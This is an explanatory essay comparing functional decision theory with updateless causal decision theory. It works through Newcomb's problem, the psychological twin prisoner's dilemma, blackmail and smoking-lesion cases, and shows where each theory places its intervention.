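# Functional decision theory and updateless causal decision theory: does the difference lie in how the agent is modelled?

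## The question and the two dilemmas that raise it

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless causal decision theory (updateless CDT) are theories of rational choice that grew out of a dispute about how an agent should choose when someone has already predicted the choice, or when someone else is sure to reason the same way. The terms of that dispute come from two earlier theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under both FDT and updateless CDT, the agent should ask which plan looked best before it learned what it now knows. But the two theories recommend different choices in some problems. One explanation is that they differ only in whether they treat an agent as a single physical object or as an algorithm that may run in several places at once.

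### Reading a needle and pushing it

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how much an agent wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. CDT and EDT both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they differ on what "if" means in this definition.

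A commuter with a barometer in her hall gives rain a 20% chance before she looks at it. This is her prior, the probability she holds before making an observation. The needle is low on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, so a low reading should raise her estimate to two in three (0.16 out of 0.24). If she instead pushes the needle down with her finger without reading it first, the chance of rain is still 20%. Her push is an intervention. In the causal models of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), an intervention deletes the equation that normally determines a variable and gives the variable a fixed value. The variables downstream of it, meaning those it affects, change accordingly, and everything else stays the same. A housemate who trusts the barometer may now pick up an umbrella, but the push doesn't affect the weather. Setting a variable X to the value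 x in this way is usually written do(X = x).

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by supposing she has learned that she performed it and working out how good that news would be. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) treats the act as an intervention and counts only what it would cause. With A for the act and U for the utility, EDT maximises E(U | A = a) and CDT maximises E(U | do(A = a)).

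A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The commuter has four: always carry an umbrella, never carry one, carry one only when the needle is low, or carry one only when it is high. Suppose she loses 2 units of utility by carrying the umbrella and 10 by getting soaked. Under her prior, her expected loss is lowest, at 0.88, if she carries it only on a low reading. It is 2 if she always or never carries it, and 3.12 if she carries it only on a high reading. She would make the same choice after seeing the needle, because going without an umbrella has an expected loss of about 6.7 on a low reading and about 0.5 on a high one, compared with 2 for carrying it.

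An updateless theory evaluates choices by the prior even after the agent has made the observation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), an early proposal of this kind, has no explicit step at which the agent revises its probabilities based on what it sees. This makes no difference for the commuter, because the weather does not depend on her plans. It matters when something in the world depends on what she would do, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

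### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of that sort, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and she has since gone away. The agent can take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

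| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) spells out conditions that most statements of the problem omit. The predictor cannot see the future, and she is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode. Nothing the agent knows about herself should change her confidence that the prediction is correct, given her choice. This last condition is easy to break. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, can infer that the closed box is empty. She then faces a different problem, and even most supporters of EDT would tell her to take both.

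EDT recommends taking one box. If the agent learned that she had one-boxed, she should be 99% confident that the million was there, which makes one-boxing worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. By the same reasoning, two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Neal computes that EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

CDT recommends taking both boxes. The closed box is already full or empty, and the choice cannot change that. If q is the agent's probability that it is full, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing has $1,000 more, whatever q is. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because two-boxing does better than one-boxing in every state of the world.

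Dominance arguments can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Supporters of CDT answer that in Newcomb's problem, taking the second box does not change what is in the first, so the dominance argument is sound. Their opponents hold that the choice and the contents are still connected, through evidence or in some other way that the word "cause" does not cover. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and defends two-boxing whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns.

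One-boxers generally end up richer, and much of the literature concerns how to interpret that. Defenders of CDT commonly reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that causal decision theorists can concede that, before the prediction, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, while maintaining that one-boxing itself is still irrational at the time of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a contract. If a CDT agent is offered a binding commitment to take one box before the prediction, she will eagerly accept, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box. So CDT favours committing to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes after it, although the agent's goals have not changed.

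A variant in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) widens the gap. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box upon seeing it. An agent who sees the million and updates on that observation is certain what the boxes contain, and can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both. An agent who instead evaluates policies by her prior will prefer a policy of leaving the $1,000, because people who would take it seldom see the million.

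### The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma

The other dilemma has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations.

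The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem in every cell, with the twin's act in place of the prediction. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) showed the similarity by redescribing the prisoner's options. Under one option, the prisoner earns nothing and his partner receives a million dollars in an opaque box.

A CDT agent defects, because her act does not affect what her twin does, and whatever her twin does, she gains $1,000 by defecting. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperation would show that her twin had cooperated too, and she prefers $1,000,000 to $1,000. If the twins matched only 99% of the time, her expected payoffs would again be $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes CDT's side and calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious",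 meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce it.

The story has to specify how alike the twins are, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the likeness strict. The player knows that the same source code will compile into the same policy for both players, and she can find out what the policy does only by deciding. This makes it hard to say that her decision settles only her own act, but it is equally hard to identify anything that travels from one room to the other.

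The two dilemmas differ in when a CDT agent would see a point in committing herself. A contract signed before the prediction helps in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examines the person who signed it. But a CDT agent who could bind herself to cooperate with her twin would see no point in it, unless she could do so before whatever made the twins alike. So a theory that merely moves CDT's evaluation to an earlier time may handle predictors well and still have trouble with twins.

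### Where the question was put

FDT tells an agent to choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results wherever anything computes or predicts that function. It recommends one-boxing and cooperating with the twin. Yudkowsky and Soares take the larger winnings of FDT agents in such cases as an argument for the theory. In September 2022 a writer using the name SMK objected to that way of arguing in a post on LessWrong, the forum where Dai's proposal had also appeared. A commenter suggested comparing the theories in a simulated world where agents following each one repeatedly meet predictors, much as the political scientist Robert Axelrod had strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma compete. SMK replied that the FDT agents and the updateless CDT agents in that world would differ only in how they see themselves in relation to their environment. SMK allowed that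 the FDT agents might finish with more money, but said the question would then be which picture of the agent is accurate.

This exchange mixes three claims that need separate tests. The most basic is that FDT and updateless CDT share a decision rule. If they do, we should be able to write the rule once, with a blank for "the agent", and recover each theory by filling in the blank. If some further change is needed, for instance in what an intervention can act on, the claim fails as stated.

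Even if the two theories shared a rule, the way they model the agent might not explain every difference in their results. Two agents can apply the same rule and still choose differently because they evaluate their policies as of different moments or hold different beliefs about where they are. Theories can also agree for reasons other than how they model the agent. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that CDT itself would then recommend taking one box, since the agent could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. The argument relies on this uncertainty and does not require her to think of herself as an algorithm.

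The boldest claim is that results are therefore no reason to prefer either theory. Part of its appeal comes from Sjölander's separate complaint that authors often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Yudkowsky and Soares name a measure, the utility an agent could expect on average if she faced the dilemma repeatedly, though a critic can still ask why that measure should decide the matter. But even if the way the agent is modelled explained every difference in winnings, the claim would also require that winnings are no evidence of whether a model is correct. The twin dilemma gives a reason to doubt this. By stipulation, the other player will do whatever the agent does. If an agent's model of herself leaves that fact out, the omission may be why she wins only $1,000.

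## What updateless causal decision theory says

An agent following updateless CDT judges her options by the physical effects of an intervention, as a CDT agent does. But she compares whole policies rather than single acts, and she uses her prior even after making an observation.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the difference with a case of blackmail. A trading program has grown rich, and a researcher who has its source code can predict perfectly what it would do. He has written a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the program $150 million each, unless the program wires him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it pays. The researcher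 can foresee this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if he had expected the program to refuse.

### The definition

An updateless CDT program would decide in these steps:

1. Take the prior, meaning the probabilities it held before any demand arrived.
2. List the policies. Only two matter here: paying on demand and refusing.
3. Suppose, by intervention, that it has one of these policies, and trace the physical effects, including the effects on anyone who examines it. Do the same for the other policy.
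4. For each policy, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability under that supposition, and add up the results.
5. Select the policy with the highest total, and do whatever it assigns to the actual observation.

Write e for the observation, o for an outcome, and Π for the agent's policy, which can take any value π on the list. An updateless CDT agent finds the policy π that maximises

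Σₒ P(o | do(Π = π)) · U(o)

and then performs the act π(e). An ordinary CDT agent finds the act a that maximises

Σₒ P(o | e, do(A = a)) · U(o).

The CDT agent conditions on e before comparing anything, so in the blackmail case it treats the virus's release as settled. The updateless agent uses e only at the end, to look up what its chosen policy requires. Under its prior, a policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing because the researcher then never releases the virus. So it would refuse even if the demand somehow arrived.

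Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who selects policies in this way can always match one who conditions on observations, since "do whatever looks best given what I see" is one of the policies available. That is true if success is measured by the prior, but critics of updateless theories doubt that it should be.

### Where the intervention falls

The expression do(Π = π) stands for a change to the agent's policy. A policy is hard to locate in the causal order, so the definition is incomplete until it specifies where the change happens.

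Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* represents Newcomb's problem with a single causal graph. The agent's policy affects both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the closed box, and her payoff depends on both the act and the box's contents. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, while an agent following policy-based CDT, the theory Barnett defends, uses the same graph but intervenes on the policy.

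A policy-level intervention changes the agent before the predictor examines her, so it also affects the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, a one-boxing policy is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing policy $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but it uses the 99% as a measure of how strongly her choice indicates what was predicted, while updateless CDT uses it as a measure of how reliably her policy causes the matching prediction.

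An act-level intervention changes only what the agent does when she reaches for the boxes, and leaves the prediction as it was. CDT's dominance argument then applies. Two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, so by that argument the agent should two-box whatever she expects to do. An agent who is confident that she is a one-boxer might think the closed box 99% likely to be full, and compare $990,000 for one-boxing with $991,000 for two-boxing. An agent who expects to two-box might think it 1% likely to be full, and compare $10,000 with $11,000.

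*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes how one could, in principle, estimate the quantities a CDT agent needs by finding many similar agents facing the same problem, assigning them acts at random, and recording their winnings. If the experimenter assigns the acts after the predictor has left, both groups find the million equally often, and the two-boxers average $1,000 more. If she assigns policies before the predictor arrives, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

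Under the act-level reading, an agent who acts only once gains nothing from being updateless. Her act cannot affect what she has already observed, so the value of a policy is

Σₑ P(e) · Σₒ P(o | e, do(A = π(e))) · U(o).

Each term of the outer sum depends only on the act that the policy assigns to one observation. The best policy therefore assigns to each observation the act that is best for that observation alone, which is the act CDT recommends. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contains a similar proposition about agents who act repeatedly. If intervening on a policy means only intervening on the acts that the agent will perform from now on, then policy-based and act-based causal evaluation are the same. Π makes a difference only if it stands for something that already existed for the predictor to examine.

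Intervening earlier, on the policy rather than the act, sometimes works only if the agent also evaluates policies using her prior. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, suppose the agent sees the million. If she intervenes on her policy but still conditions on what she sees, she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If she uses her prior, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when she sees the million and taking it when the large box is empty is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both boxes is worth $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000.

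| How the agent evaluates her options | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes, million visible |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on the act, after updating (CDT) | Takes both | Takes both |
| Intervenes on the act, using the prior | Takes both | Takes both |
| Intervenes on the policy, after updating | Takes one | Takes both |
| Intervenes on the policy, using the prior | Takes one | Takes one |

Policy-level CDT can also disagree with EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people want to smoke and usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would suggest she has the lesion. Barnett argues that an agent who intervenes on her policy should smoke, since being the kind of person who smokes does not cause the lesion. But if the lesion influences her choices, perhaps it is part of the physical state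 that makes up her policy, and intervening on the policy would change the lesion too. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

### Agents who never chose a policy

Most agents who meet a predictor have not committed to one-boxing beforehand, which is a problem for explaining the policy-level reading as a commitment. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains it this way, claiming that an updateless CDT agent one-boxes because committing to it before the predictor reads her source code, and then following through, would cause a good result.

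Barnett answers that they don't need to have made one. In deciding to one-box, an agent also decides to be the kind of agent who one-boxes, and to have been that kind when the predictor examined her. Barnett places the intervention on the earliest physical thing that faithfully represents the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. Requiring faithful representation prevents the policy from being placed ever further back in time. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the world determines what everyone will do, but an agent choosing between boxes has no control over that state.

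An agent who reasons this way need not assume she made preparations she may have neglected. Barnett gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, with $100 off for anyone who preregistered last year. She cannot remember whether she did, and gives it probability p. Joining gains her $50 if she preregistered and loses her $50 if she did not, so its expected value is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars. She should join only if p is at least one half. Barnett gets this sensible answer by counting only the present decision as part of the policy and treating preregistration as a fact about the past. If the policy also covered preregistration, the agent would join because of a discount she might not have.

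*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a harder version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Suppose she bases it on the agent's parents. Nothing that implemented the agent's policy existed at the time, so intervening on the policy cannot change the prediction. The agent should then take both boxes on either the policy-level or the act-level reading.

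The advice changes if the predictor read a complete design for an agent that someone built later. Under Barnett's rule, the design already represents the policy, so the agent should take one box. The intervention then changes a document that existed before the agent and that someone else may have written. This is still a physical intervention, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent is one particular physical object.

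### Commitments and "son of CDT"

A real commitment can affect only the predictions that come after it. In one variant in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost her $2,000 if she two-boxes. If she can sign before the prediction, CDT recommends signing. She will then one-box because the $2,000 penalty outweighs the extra $1,000 from two-boxing, and with a 99% accurate predictor she can expect $690,000 instead of $11,000. Signing after the prediction would not benefit her. An updateless CDT agent who uses a policy-level intervention would one-box without a contract and save the $300,000.

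An agent that can edit its own code may be able to commit itself without paying for it. Arbital uses the name "Son of CDT" for the successor a CDT agent would write if it expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t will arrange to act from then on in whatever way would have been best according to interventions made at t. The successor will one-box if the predictor examines it after t, but will two-box if she based her prediction on an examination before t.

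The same limit applies to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Before it is copied, a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change, but it will not do so afterwards.

Anyone who holds an old version of the code can exploit this. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case, the researcher with the virus obtains the agent's original code before the agent can rewrite itself. In Barnett's account of the reasoning, the CDT agent assumes that rewriting itself cannot change p, its probability that the researcher will blackmail it. Its expected loss is $150 million × p if it binds itself to refuse and $100 million × p if it remains willing to pay, so it leaves itself unprotected. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the protective change.

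They think updateless CDT gives the wrong answer here too, and conclude that the agent should suppose a change in its algorithm's output rather than in its hardware, which leads to FDT. Barnett disagrees, because the researcher's copy came from the original source code. Intervening on that code changes the copy's behaviour, and therefore the researcher's prediction, as well as what the agent itself will do later. An agent that intervenes there will refuse to pay, and the researcher will not release the virus.

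Barnett attributes the disagreement to when the intervention on the policy takes place. Soares and Fallenstein intervene on the agent after it has become separate from the copy, whereas Barnett intervenes on the code from which both came. Each result follows from the intervention assumed, so a claim that updateless CDT does better or worse than another theory is incomplete unless it says when the intervention takes place. Son of CDT does not leave this time open, because its cutoff is the moment when some agent actually did the rewriting.

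### Earlier theories of plans and dispositions

Philosophers had proposed theories of this general kind before the debate about FDT. Meacham arrived at his through an argument about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. In the example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many she loses 10 units. Accepting one more piece never changes whether the total number is finite or infinite, so under both CDT and EDT she should accept every piece, provided she treats her choices as independent. The pieces add up to 1 unit of utility, so after the loss she ends up with −9.

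The philosophers who devised the case, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, thought it showed only that binding is useful. Meacham replies that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes her situation, and does not excuse a theory that advises her badly without it. He proposes cohesive decision theory, under which she does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It selects the comprehensive strategy S, a function from every decision problem she could face to an available act, that maximises

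Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) · iu(wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is a possible world, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon stands for either causal or evidential supposition. The causal version closely resembles updateless CDT with a policy-level intervention at the start of the agent's life. It should still recommend taking both boxes when the prediction came before the agent's birth, since Meacham accepts that a CDT agent able to bind herself could not influence that prediction. In a variant, he replaces the initial utilities with current ones and averages over what the agent now thinks her initial probabilities might have been.

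In the 1980s, David Gauthier evaluated dispositions first and judged acts by the dispositions they express. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a commenter who describes a similar change of view about Newcomb's problem. He had been asking which decision would pay best at the time, and came to think he should have asked which decision theory would lead to the greatest payoff.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* offers a more defensible formulation of Gauthier's theory. Fisher concedes that intuitions about cases don't strongly favor either his version or CDT, but argues that his version better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. Dispositional theories resemble the policy-level reading because a disposition is a lasting state that a predictor can detect before the agent acts.

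The most profitable disposition depends on which predictors an agent expects to meet. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a demon who effectively gives a million dollars to anyone he believes has a two-boxing disposition. An agent who expected to meet this demon as often as Newcomb's predictor might do better as a two-boxer.

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent carries out a plan she has actually adopted, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. If she adopted the plan before the prediction, her behaviour matches policy-level updateless CDT. If she meets the predictor without a plan, the theory gives her no evident reason to depart from CDT. Meacham says that cohesive decision theory, unlike the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. But cohesive decision theory only permits Eve to stop taking pieces, whereas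 resolute choice requires her to stop if she planned to.

### Acting on a superseded prior

The main objection to all updateless theories is that an agent should act on its current beliefs. If the blackmailed program knows that the virus is out, refusing to pay costs it an extra $50 million. It seems perverse to accept that loss because of a calculation that assumes the researcher might still hold back.

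Meacham says that several people raised this complaint, and he gives two replies. First, the agent does use what she has learned, because the act her strategy assigns depends on her current beliefs. She sets those beliefs aside only when ranking strategies. Second, he thinks the complaint is hard to state without begging the question. A critic who uses "reasonable" to mean what standard decision theory recommends has assumed that cohesive decision theory is wrong, while the agent is already reasonable if the word means what cohesive decision theory recommends. He thinks the reason to accept the theory is that it gives more plausible advice.

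Barnett relies on a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranded traveller in the desert and will take her home only if he believes her promise of a reward. She cannot lie convincingly. A traveller who follows CDT knows that once she is home she will see no point in paying, so she cannot convince the driver and he leaves her in the desert. An updateless traveller would pay, so the driver believes her and takes her home.

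This shows why someone might want to be an updateless agent, but causal decision theorists can agree and still deny that paying is rational once the agent is home. They can say the same about one-boxing. Barnett acknowledges that the argument has limits. In a related case, the agent must pay because of a coin toss that has already gone against her. Barnett knows of no compelling argument for this result but accepts it.

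Defenders of updateless theories also disagree about which prior to use. Meacham favours the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence. Barnett finds these hard to justify, and thinks Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier point in time rather than from less evidence. Barnett's view is correct for opaque boxes, where an agent who intervenes on her policy takes one box whether or not she updates. But it does not explain why she should leave the $1,000 when she can see the million, or pay the driver after a safe return. For those cases, Barnett adds a rule that the agent must not condition on anything she observes after her policy is set and before she acts. Since Barnett dates an artificial agent's policy to its original source code, the rule excludes everything the agent has observed, and the resulting prior may not be far from Meacham's.

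## What functional decision theory says

In the retro blackmail case, Soares and Fallenstein wanted the agent to suppose a change in its algorithm's output, not in its hardware. Under FDT, the agent should treat every choice this way and pick the best output for its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares define the decision function as a fixed mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act.

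### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if their designs differ. They agree because they compute the same sum, without any signal passing between them. The observer can't be certain, since a cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the circuits.

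Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. This means that if the function had a different output, both systems would behave differently.

If humans and aliens on different sides of the universe had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree, though no shared event would explain it. On Earth, the agreement could be mistaken for ordinary causation because any two calculators share much of their history. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively, since she would write something else if it showed something else.

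Two things can also be correlated without either depending on the other. Suppose the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, gives an example closer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. She will almost always be right about blue-eyed people, but her prediction doesn't depend on how any of them decides. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, so FDT does not recommend one-boxing against every accurate predictor.

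FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. The predictor might simulate the agent or reason about it with pencil and paper. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may look up each person in an appointment book. If the book reliably lists where people will decide to go, its entries depend on their decision functions, even though Death knows nothing about how those functions work.

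The timing of the prediction makes no difference to FDT either, even if the predictor finished her work before the agent was born. An updateless CDT agent can't affect a prediction made that early unless a design for the agent already existed. For an FDT agent, the prediction depends on the agent's decision function if the predictor studied the agent's parents and worked out what their child would decide, but not if she only used facts about the parents as correlates of the decision, as she might use eye colour.

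### The two rules side by side

A CDT agent needs a model of the world that consists of a probability distribution P and a diagram G whose arrows show what causes what. An FDT agent's model also has P and G, but it includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One such variable might stand for 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. The arrows in G then show what depends on these outputs as well as what depends on physical events.

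With e for the observation, A for the act and U for the utility, as before, the rules are:

CDT(P, G, e) = argmaxₐ E(U | do(A = a), e)

FDT(P, G, e) = argmaxₐ E(U | do(F(P, G, e) = a))

Here argmaxₐ gives the act a that maximizes what follows it, and E is the expected value under P. The variable F(P, G, e) in the agent's model represents the output of her decision function for inputs P, G and e. On the left, FDT(P, G, e) is the output itself, the act she chooses.

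The variable F refers to the model that contains it, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent can have a variable for a quantity without knowing its value. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

A CDT agent intervenes on the physical fact of what her body does, while an FDT agent intervenes on the logical fact of what her function outputs. CDT's rule also conditions on the observation e. In FDT's rule, e appears only as an input to F, so a different observation would change which variable the agent intervenes on but not her probabilities.

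Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the effect. Suppose the agent sees the million. Her diagram has a variable F(full) for her function's output when she sees a full box, and a variable F(empty) for its output when she sees an empty one. The prediction depends on F(full) and determines what is in the box, and therefore which of the two outputs controls her act.

The FDT agent sees a full box, so she intervenes on F(full), the output of her decision function for that observation. If she sets it to "take one box", a 99% accurate predictor fills the box 99% of the time, and she gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases she finds the box empty, and gets $1,000 if F(empty) is "take both". If q is her probability that F(empty) is "take both", one-boxing is worth $990,000 + $10q. If she sets F(full) to "take both boxes", the box is full only 1% of the time, and the expected total is $10,010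 + $990q. An agent who finds the large box empty does best to take both, so q should be 1, which makes one-boxing worth $990,010 and two-boxing worth $11,000. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000, although she can already see the million. An updateless CDT agent with a policy-level intervention compares the same two figures.

This reasoning doesn't lead the agent to refuse every threat. In a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and acts only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the blackmailer made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, paying would be cheaper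 and the agent would pay.

### The function in the diagram

In an FDT agent's diagram, the decision function has its own node. Arrows run from this node to her act, to every prediction of the function's output, and to the act of every other system that computes the function. When she intervenes on the node, all these acts and predictions change together.

No physical event can have an arrow into the node, because no event can change what a function outputs for given inputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies this to a brain lesion that affects people's choices. The lesion may influence which algorithm controls a person's behaviour, but it can't change the output of the FDT function.

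This helps with the smoking lesion problem, where Barnett had trouble saying whether the lesion is part of an agent's policy or only influences it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion gives people a taste for smoking and so determines which of two decision functions they run. Suppose the agent has the taste but can't tell, and assigns probability p to having the lesion. When she imagines that the function with the taste outputs "smoke", p does not change. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion, so its expected value is higher by $1,000 × p. Yudkowsky and Soares still advise philosophers to abandon the problem, because it requires an agent to choose without knowing her own desires.

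The diagram for the psychological twin dilemma is simpler. The twins have the same beliefs, goals and observations, so a single node F stands for the output of both. Arrows lead from F to the agent's act and to her twin's act, which together determine her payoff. A CDT agent's intervention does not change her twin's act. In the table, c is her probability that the twin cooperates.

| Intervention | Agent | Twin | Agent's expected payoff |
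|---|---|---|---|
| CDT: do(A = cooperate) | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability c | $1,000,000c |
| CDT: do(A = defect) | Defects | Cooperates with probability c | $1,000,000c + $1,000 |
| FDT: do(F = cooperate) | Cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 |
| FDT: do(F = defect) | Defects | Defects | $1,000 |

The CDT agent defects, as before. The FDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. She never considers the outcomes in which one twin cooperates and the other defects.

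CDT's dominance argument depends on those outcomes, because it changes one twin's act while holding the other's fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that each way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which theory is right. A causal decision theorist can reply that the twin is another person in another room, out of the agent's reach. But both sides agree about the rooms and what passes between them, and their disagreement is about whether the agent may treat F as something she sets.

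An EDT agent also cooperates with her twin, but EDT and FDT disagree about a case that both papers on FDT discuss. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then writes to ask her for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

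An EDT agent who gets this letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. In an FDT agent's diagram, an arrow runs from the function to the letter, but not to the termites. If t is the probability of termites, a function that outputs "pay" has an expected loss of $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t), while one that outputs "refuse" has an expected loss of $1,000,000t, so the FDT agent refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying would not remove any termites.

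### Choosing acts or policies

FDT's rule as written selects one act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread about their paper, Soares added that he knew of no exception.

A commenter replied with a game about coloured rooms. Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each must press button A or B. If they press different buttons, they get $100 each. Suppose both run the same decision function, F. The person in the red room can intervene on F(red) but must take F(blue) as given. If she thinks F(blue) is equally likely to be A or B, each button has an expected value of $50 to her. If both people break the tie by pressing A, they get nothing. An agent who chooses policies can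 select "A in the red room, B in the blue room", which is worth $100.

The commenter also described a version with one person and a predictor, who works out which button the person would have pressed in a room of the other colour. So the exception for several agents has to cover predictors as well, and predictors are what most of this debate is about. The policy version of FDT is therefore the better one to compare with updateless CDT. Its agent finds the policy π that maximises

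E(U | do(F(P, G) = π))

and then performs π(e). Here F(P, G) stands for the whole plan that her decision function implements. The rule has the same form as updateless CDT's, with the decision function in the place of the physical policy Π.

### Supposing the impossible

Logic determines a function's output for a given input. If an agent's decision function outputs "cooperate" in the twin dilemma, there is no possible world in which it outputs "defect" on the same input. So when she compares what would follow if it output "cooperate" with what would follow if it output "defect", one of the two suppositions is always logically impossible. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they have no accepted account of which counterpossibles are true.

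Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a version of the rule that uses an operator called "true", which would give the probabilities that hold if some logical sentence were true. They don't know how to define this operator, so they assume that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on her function, and they apply the ordinary do operator to the diagram.

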